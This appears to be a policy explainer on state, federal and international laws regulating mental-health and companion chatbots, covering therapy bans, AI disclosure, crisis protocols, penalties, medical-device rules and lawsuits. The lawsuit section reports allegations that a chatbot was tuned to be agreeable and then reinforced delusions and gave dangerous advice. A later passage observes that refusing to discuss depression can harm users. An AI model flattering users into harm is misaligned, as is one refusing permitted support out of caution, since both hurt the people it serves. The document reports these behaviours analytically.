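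A company could test whether higher rubric scores lead to better outcomes by randomly assigning consenting users to two versions of its chatbot that score differently but are both above its safety threshold. If people using the higher-scoring version were no more likely to reach human help or feel better over the following weeks, the company would have reason to change the rubric.

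## Meeting the laws and professional standards

American states began passing laws on emotional-support chatbots in 2025, before anyone had shown which safeguards improve users' lives. Some ban AI therapy. Others regulate what a chatbot may call itself, what it must do in a crisis, how it treats children or what its maker reports to the state. Medical-device law adds further rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Each law defines the products it covers differently, so a chatbot can be lawful in one state and unlawful in another.

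### Therapy only from a licensed professional

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, one of the strictest laws, took effect in August 2025. It bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as a service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health. "Improve" could cover almost any emotional-support chatbot, but the act exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot that composes a new answer for each user is self-help material or a service.

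Licensed therapists in Illinois may use AI for appointments, billing and notes, but they can't let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or "detect emotions or mental states". The ban on detection could interfere with safety monitoring, because a clinic that used software to flag signs of suicidal thoughts in clients' messages might break the law even if a therapist read every flag.

Vermont and Rhode Island adopted similar bans in June 2026 but gave clinicians more freedom to use AI. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lets mental-health professionals use AI tools if they review and approve the care. It also allows studies that a research ethics board has approved. Illinois has no such exemption for research, so a trial like Therabot's, which recruited the public through adverts, could be unlawful there. The Rhode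 Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) appears to let therapists give their own patients a chatbot to talk to if they oversee its use. It also exempts any AI tool that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared.

### No claim to be a therapist

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) applies to anyone who operates or provides an AI system for people in the state. They may not state or imply that the system can provide professional mental-health care, or knowingly program it to make that claim. They also may not call the system, or any character in it, a therapist, counsellor, psychiatrist or doctor. A companion chatbot that introduced itself as a therapist would probably break this rule even if it was labelled entertainment in the small print. The law also bans any system "specifically programmed"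 to do what would count as professional care if a person did it.

Tennessee's law is less than a page long and covers only claims about AI systems. Since July 2026, it has barred anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising it, or representing it to the public, as a qualified mental-health professional or as able to act as one. LexBlog reports that state senator Bo Watson objected that the wording could apply to developers separately and stifle innovation. On a plain reading, though, a developer is responsible only for its own claims, not for those of every company that builds on its model.

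A ban on advertising chatbots as therapists is easy to enforce, because officials can read the adverts. It also protects people who would trust a chatbot more because of a false title. But a company can comply by deleting the word "therapist" from its website and leaving the chatbot unchanged.

### Telling users that they are talking to AI

Utah allows AI therapy chatbots but regulates how companies sell them. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), a mental-health chatbot must disclose that it is AI before someone first uses it, again if they return after more than a week, and whenever they ask. The company may not sell users' messages or use them to target adverts. The law covers only generative chatbots, so a fully scripted program like the 2017 version of Woebot would probably fall outside it.

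Utah also offers companies a legal defence if the state accuses them of unlicensed or unprofessional practice. To qualify, a company must file a written safety policy with the state and follow it. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in development, how the company responds to acute danger and how it puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit. The company must also test the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards to ensure it poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. This standard is sensible but very hard to meet, because the trials so far are too small to compare rare, serious harms.

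New York's law on companion chatbots, *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours in a long one. Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots can fail much sooner than three hours into a conversation. Many users also know that they are talking to software, and some prefer it for that reason, so the notice tells them nothing new.

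### Crisis protocols, children and annual reports

New York also requires companies that offer an AI companion to have a crisis protocol. They must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer users who express them to a crisis service. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, has a similar requirement for users of every age and makes companies publish the details of their protocol.

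SB 243 adds protections when a company knows that a user is a minor. The company must tell the child that the chatbot is AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. Requiring knowledge weakens these protections, because a company that never checks ages has fewer duties. The company must also warn everyone, whatever their age, that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

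From July 2027, companies covered by SB 243 must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and describe their protocols. The office will publish data from these reports. Rhode Island's AI companion law takes effect in January 2027 and also covers threats to harm other people. From July 2027, companies there must report to the attorney general how often their safety protocols were triggered, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026).

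These referral counts will be hard to interpret. A company whose classifier raises many false alarms will report more referrals than one whose classifier misses people in danger, although the second product may be worse. California requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, but it doesn't require companies to report error rates. Regulators would learn more if companies also reported how many at-risk users the classifier had missed, as judged by a clinician's audit, and how many users who received a referral reached someone.

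### What a published protocol contains

Anthropic's published protocol is an example of how a company can comply with a law like SB 243. It describes the classifier and crisis banner on Claude.ai, which also cover users who are worried about someone else. Anthropic trains Claude to stay supportive and encourage users to contact people they trust, and has a separate procedure for concerns that users or outsiders report.

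Some of the protocol's wording closely follows California's requirements. For example, it refers to evidence-based methods and warns that the service may not suit minors, although Anthropic already requires Claude.ai users to be adults.

This document describes the safeguards but doesn't show how well they work. It gives no detection rate or time limit for responding to an outside report, and it doesn't explain what Claude should do if someone declines the offered help. SB 243 doesn't require any of these details. A company that builds its own product on Claude can't adopt the document unchanged, because the automated detection it describes runs on Anthropic's consumer service. If the law covers the company's product, the company needs its own protocol and detection system.

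### Penalties and who can sue

| Law | Main demand | Maximum penalty | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Licensed professional for therapy | $10,000 per violation | State licensing department |
| Vermont | Licensed or other recognised professional | Remedies under consumer-protection law | Attorney general and private parties |
| Rhode Island, therapy | Licensed professional for therapy | Stated only for breaches of confidentiality | State health office can investigate |
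| Nevada | No claim to provide care, no AI built to provide it | $15,000 per violation | State health division |
| Tennessee | No claim to be a professional | $5,000 per violation, plus damages in private suits | State and private parties |
| Utah | Disclosure and privacy | $2,500 per violation | State consumer-protection division |
| New York | Crisis protocol and notices | $15,000 a day | Attorney general |
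| California | Crisis protocol, protection of minors, reports | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Anyone injured by a violation |
| Rhode Island, companions | Crisis protocol, notices, reports | $15,000 a day | Attorney general |

New York's maximum fine comes to about $5.5 million over a full year. That could close a small company, but one the size of OpenAI could easily afford it. Fines charged per violation could add up to much more. If a regulator in Nevada counted each of 1,000 users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $15 million, though the law doesn't specify how to count violations.

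Someone who sues under SB 243 must show that a breach of the law injured them. A harmful reply may not be enough if the company had a protocol, published it and followed it. New York's law gives users no equivalent right to sue, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. In Nevada, a company may face more than a fine, because existing law makes it a crime to provide certain professional services without a licence, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada passes law limiting AI use for mental and behavioral healthcare* (2025).

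### Approval as a medical device

In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease or other condition. The FDA judges that intention from the maker's claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. The maker of a new kind of device usually has to show that the device is reasonably safe and effective before selling it. If the maker breaks the rules, the government can seize the product or ask a court to stop its sale, but users can't sue under the federal device law. The FDA mostly leaves low-risk wellness products alone, so an app marketed to help people relax faces far less scrutiny than one marketed to treat an anxiety disorder.

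The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, which advises the agency but can't make rules, met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA had not authorised any by then. The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to adults with depression, and then harder cases, such as one available without a prescription and one for children.

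This system puts the heaviest burden on companies that openly aim to treat people. Woebot's maker closed its app in June 2025, and its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation. Meanwhile, general-purpose chatbots reached far more people in distress without their makers applying for authorisation.

In British and European law, whether software counts as a medical device also depends on its intended purpose. The United Kingdom's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published guidance in February 2025 to help makers of digital mental-health products work out whether their product is a device. Uncertainty about these rules led Slingshot AI to withdraw Ash from the UK. In the European Union, a maker's labels, instructions and adverts establish the intended purpose. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an independent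 assessment before sale.

The EU's AI Act adds two rules that don't depend on a medical purpose. Since August 2026, companies must ensure that a chatbot tells people it is AI unless that is obvious, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An earlier ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system seriously distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the company intended this distortion, but must show that the chatbot exploited the vulnerability, which is more than showing that it replied badly to a vulnerable person.

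### When a user asks a general-purpose chatbot to be a therapist

Suppose Leila pays for a general-purpose chatbot to help with work. The company advertises it for writing and research, and warns in its terms that it is no substitute for professional care. One evening she asks it to act as her therapist. It agrees, remembers what she tells it, and talks to her about her depression most nights for a month. The table assumes that each law applies where she lives.

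| Rule | What it turns on | Does it reach this chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Claims to the public | No, because the company has made none |
| Nevada, ban on claims | What the company claims or knowingly programs the chatbot to claim | Probably not, unless the company knew it would call itself a therapist |
| Nevada, ban on products | Whether the company "specifically programmed" it to provide care | Probably not |
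| Illinois | Whether the company provides or offers therapy | Unclear |
| Vermont | Whether the service includes both therapeutic communication and treatment decisions | Probably not, if it only listens and comforts |
| Utah | The company's claims, or what a reasonable person would believe | Possibly |
| New York | Whether the company designed it to simulate a relationship | Probably not |
| California | Whether it can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Probably |
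| FDA device rules | The maker's intended use | Probably not |

The difference between New York and California comes from a few words in their laws. New York exempts systems that a company has "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the company's description of its product matters a great deal. California's law depends on what the chatbot can do. Its exemption for productivity and technical tools applies only if people use the bot for nothing else, so it doesn't cover the bot Leila uses for therapy.

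Before SB 243 became law, *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, similarly warned that a virtual hotel concierge that guests enjoy talking to could become a serious legal liability under the bill. This is an argument against vague definitions, but the law covers Leila's chatbot because its definition is broad. A hotel can reduce its risk by limiting the concierge to questions about the hotel, an option that the maker of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't have.

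Utah's law could also apply to this chatbot. It covers a chatbot that holds conversations like those with a therapist, if "a reasonable person would believe" that it can help someone manage a mental-health condition. Surveys showing that millions of people already use general-purpose chatbots this way would help the state argue that this one meets the definition. The company would point to the warning in its terms, and a court would have to decide how much that warning should count when few people read it.

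If a small company put the same model on a website that advertised an AI therapist, Tennessee's ban and both of Nevada's would apply immediately, and Illinois would have a much clearer case. The FDA might also treat the product as a device. Leila could get identical replies from either company, but the one that most of these rules don't cover probably has many more users in distress.

Rules based on a company's intention can discourage safety work. OpenAI's work with clinicians seems to have improved ChatGPT's replies. But the more carefully a company trains a chatbot to respond to depression, the easier it is for a regulator in Nevada to argue that the company specifically programmed it to provide care. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer a chatbot that refuses to discuss depression, even though refusing can harm users. Legislators could avoid this by stating that crisis training and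 other safeguards are not evidence of an intention to offer therapy.

A company in this position shouldn't rely on its disclaimer. It can write a crisis protocol that meets California's requirements and apply it to every user, including those who have given the chatbot a role. It should also instruct the chatbot never to claim a licence or professional training, even in character. Leila could still have the conversation she wants, and the company would be better prepared if a regulator decided its law applied.

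### State lawsuits and federal proposals

States can also use consumer-protection laws that predate chatbots and don't depend on a product's category. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in its own state courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence.

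Phillips (2026), in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, reports that the eight suits rely on state consumer-protection laws. In such cases, a state usually has to prove that a company acted unfairly or deceived people, but not that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest question in the family lawsuits. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). The safeguards would matter more to users, since a company that has only misled people about safety can fix that by changing its claims without changing the chatbot.

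OpenAI replied that it has built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. The states' claims are still allegations, and eight courts could reach different conclusions about the same product. The suits also have much less support than the 2023 litigation against Meta, which 42 attorneys general joined. But the Meta litigation shows how expensive such cases can become. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the states sued OpenAI.

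Federal proposals have focused on children. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. A month earlier, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. That inquiry collects information and doesn't impose penalties.

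A federal law could also override state laws. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. The order also called for a national law that would replace many of them but leave states their rules on child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so companies still have to comply with state laws until Congress or a court intervenes.

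### Professional and industry guidance

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) covers general-purpose chatbots as well as wellness apps. It attributes the popularity of both partly to a health system that gives providers little reason to accept insurance. The association advises people not to treat chatbots as a substitute for a qualified professional. It wants lawmakers to ban chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, set evidence-based standards for each kind of digital tool and close gaps in FDA oversight. The advisory is not legally binding, but a court or regulator could cite it as evidence of what a careful company should have known.

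The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with 145 member organisations from industry, research, the media and civil society, is trying to get AI companies to agree on how chatbots should behave and how to test them. It wants to start with measures that already have wide support, such as offering crisis resources. In March 2026 it brought together more than 50 people, including AI company staff, clinicians and people with experience of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, for a two-day workshop at OpenAI's offices in New York. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, the primer for that workshop, explains that each company mostly works alone because of legal worries and competition.

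The primer leaves difficult questions open, including how to recognise suicidal thoughts, when to involve a human and how to report results without exposing users. It does suggest that a chatbot may cause harm by abandoning someone in crisis whom it could help. It also raises the idea of treating chatbots like "gatekeepers", members of the public who learn to ask someone about suicide, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. This role is more realistic than that of a therapist and closely matches the steps clinicians want in a crisis reply.

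This work didn't initially focus on enforcement or liability, and it leaves out products that other companies build on the major developers' models. The companies building these products may need guidance most, since they often have no clinical staff and the models may have weaker safeguards when accessed through a developer interface than in the developer's own app. A voluntary standard would also have little effect on companies that ignore it, unless legislators or large customers required it.

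### Prohibition, licensing or disclosure

Supporters of prohibition argue that a service people experience as therapy should meet the standards of therapy. Representative Tina Spears, who sponsored Rhode Island's two laws, says in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Legislation enacted to provide safety guidelines for AI chatbots* (2026) that chatbots can feel like a friend or therapist but don't meet a trained therapist's professional standards. Therapists can also lose their licence if they fail in their duty of care, but a chatbot has no licence. A ban lets a state act before people are hurt, without having to prove afterwards that a conversation caused the harm.

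Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* makes the main objection to a ban, arguing that Nevada's law could prematurely deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. The trials of Therabot and Kai support part of this argument for adults with mild or moderate symptoms, but they haven't established that such chatbots are safe without screening and staff.

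A ban on purpose-built chatbots may also push people towards general-purpose ones. The best evidence is that after Ash withdrew from the United Kingdom, former users who answered a survey turned to general-purpose AI more often than to a therapist. A company's withdrawal isn't quite the same as a ban, but a state that prohibits AI therapy should expect many users to choose another chatbot over a clinician, and should have rules for those chatbots too.

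Licensing would let a company offer AI therapy once it had shown that its product met a standard. It could reward companies for testing and clinical supervision, and the state could withdraw the licence if the product got worse. Utah comes closest to this, although filing a policy there only gives a company a legal defence and doesn't recognise the chatbot as a therapist. The standard would be hard to set because nobody has agreed what "safe enough" means. A new model version can also behave differently from the one the state approved. Licensing would miss general-purpose chatbots if only companies that advertised therapy had to apply.

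Disclosure is the easiest option to implement and leaves adults free to choose. It deals with real deception, and Utah's requirement that a chatbot answer honestly when a user asks whether it is an AI seems hard to object to. But people can know they are talking to an AI and still come to harm. Sophie Rottenberg created her AI therapist, Harry, herself, so she would have learned nothing from a reminder that it wasn't human.

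All three approaches have to deal with the distinction between purpose-built and general-purpose chatbots, which the Society for Digital Mental Health (2026) considers critical. Nelson, Kalinich and Torous disagree that safety should depend on it, as they make clear in the title of their 2026 *JAMA* article, *Specialized or General-Purpose—The Wrong Question for Mental Health AI Safety*. Other evidence supports their objection. People in distress mostly use general-purpose chatbots, specialised products vary widely in quality, and a user can turn one kind into the other with a single request. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* accordingly treats a chatbot as a provider of mental-health support if the public widely uses it that way, whatever its official purpose.

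The distinction is still useful for judging evidence. A good trial of Therabot doesn't show that ChatGPT works, and a company that promises treatment should have to prove that its own product delivers it. But the distinction is a poor way to decide which chatbots need basic safeguards. Any chatbot that can hold an open-ended personal conversation should have a tested crisis protocol, extra protection for children and a ban on false professional claims, however its maker advertises it. Legislators could then require companies that offer treatment to run clinical trials and accept closer supervision, and Leila would still have the basic safeguards even though her chatbot was labelled differently.
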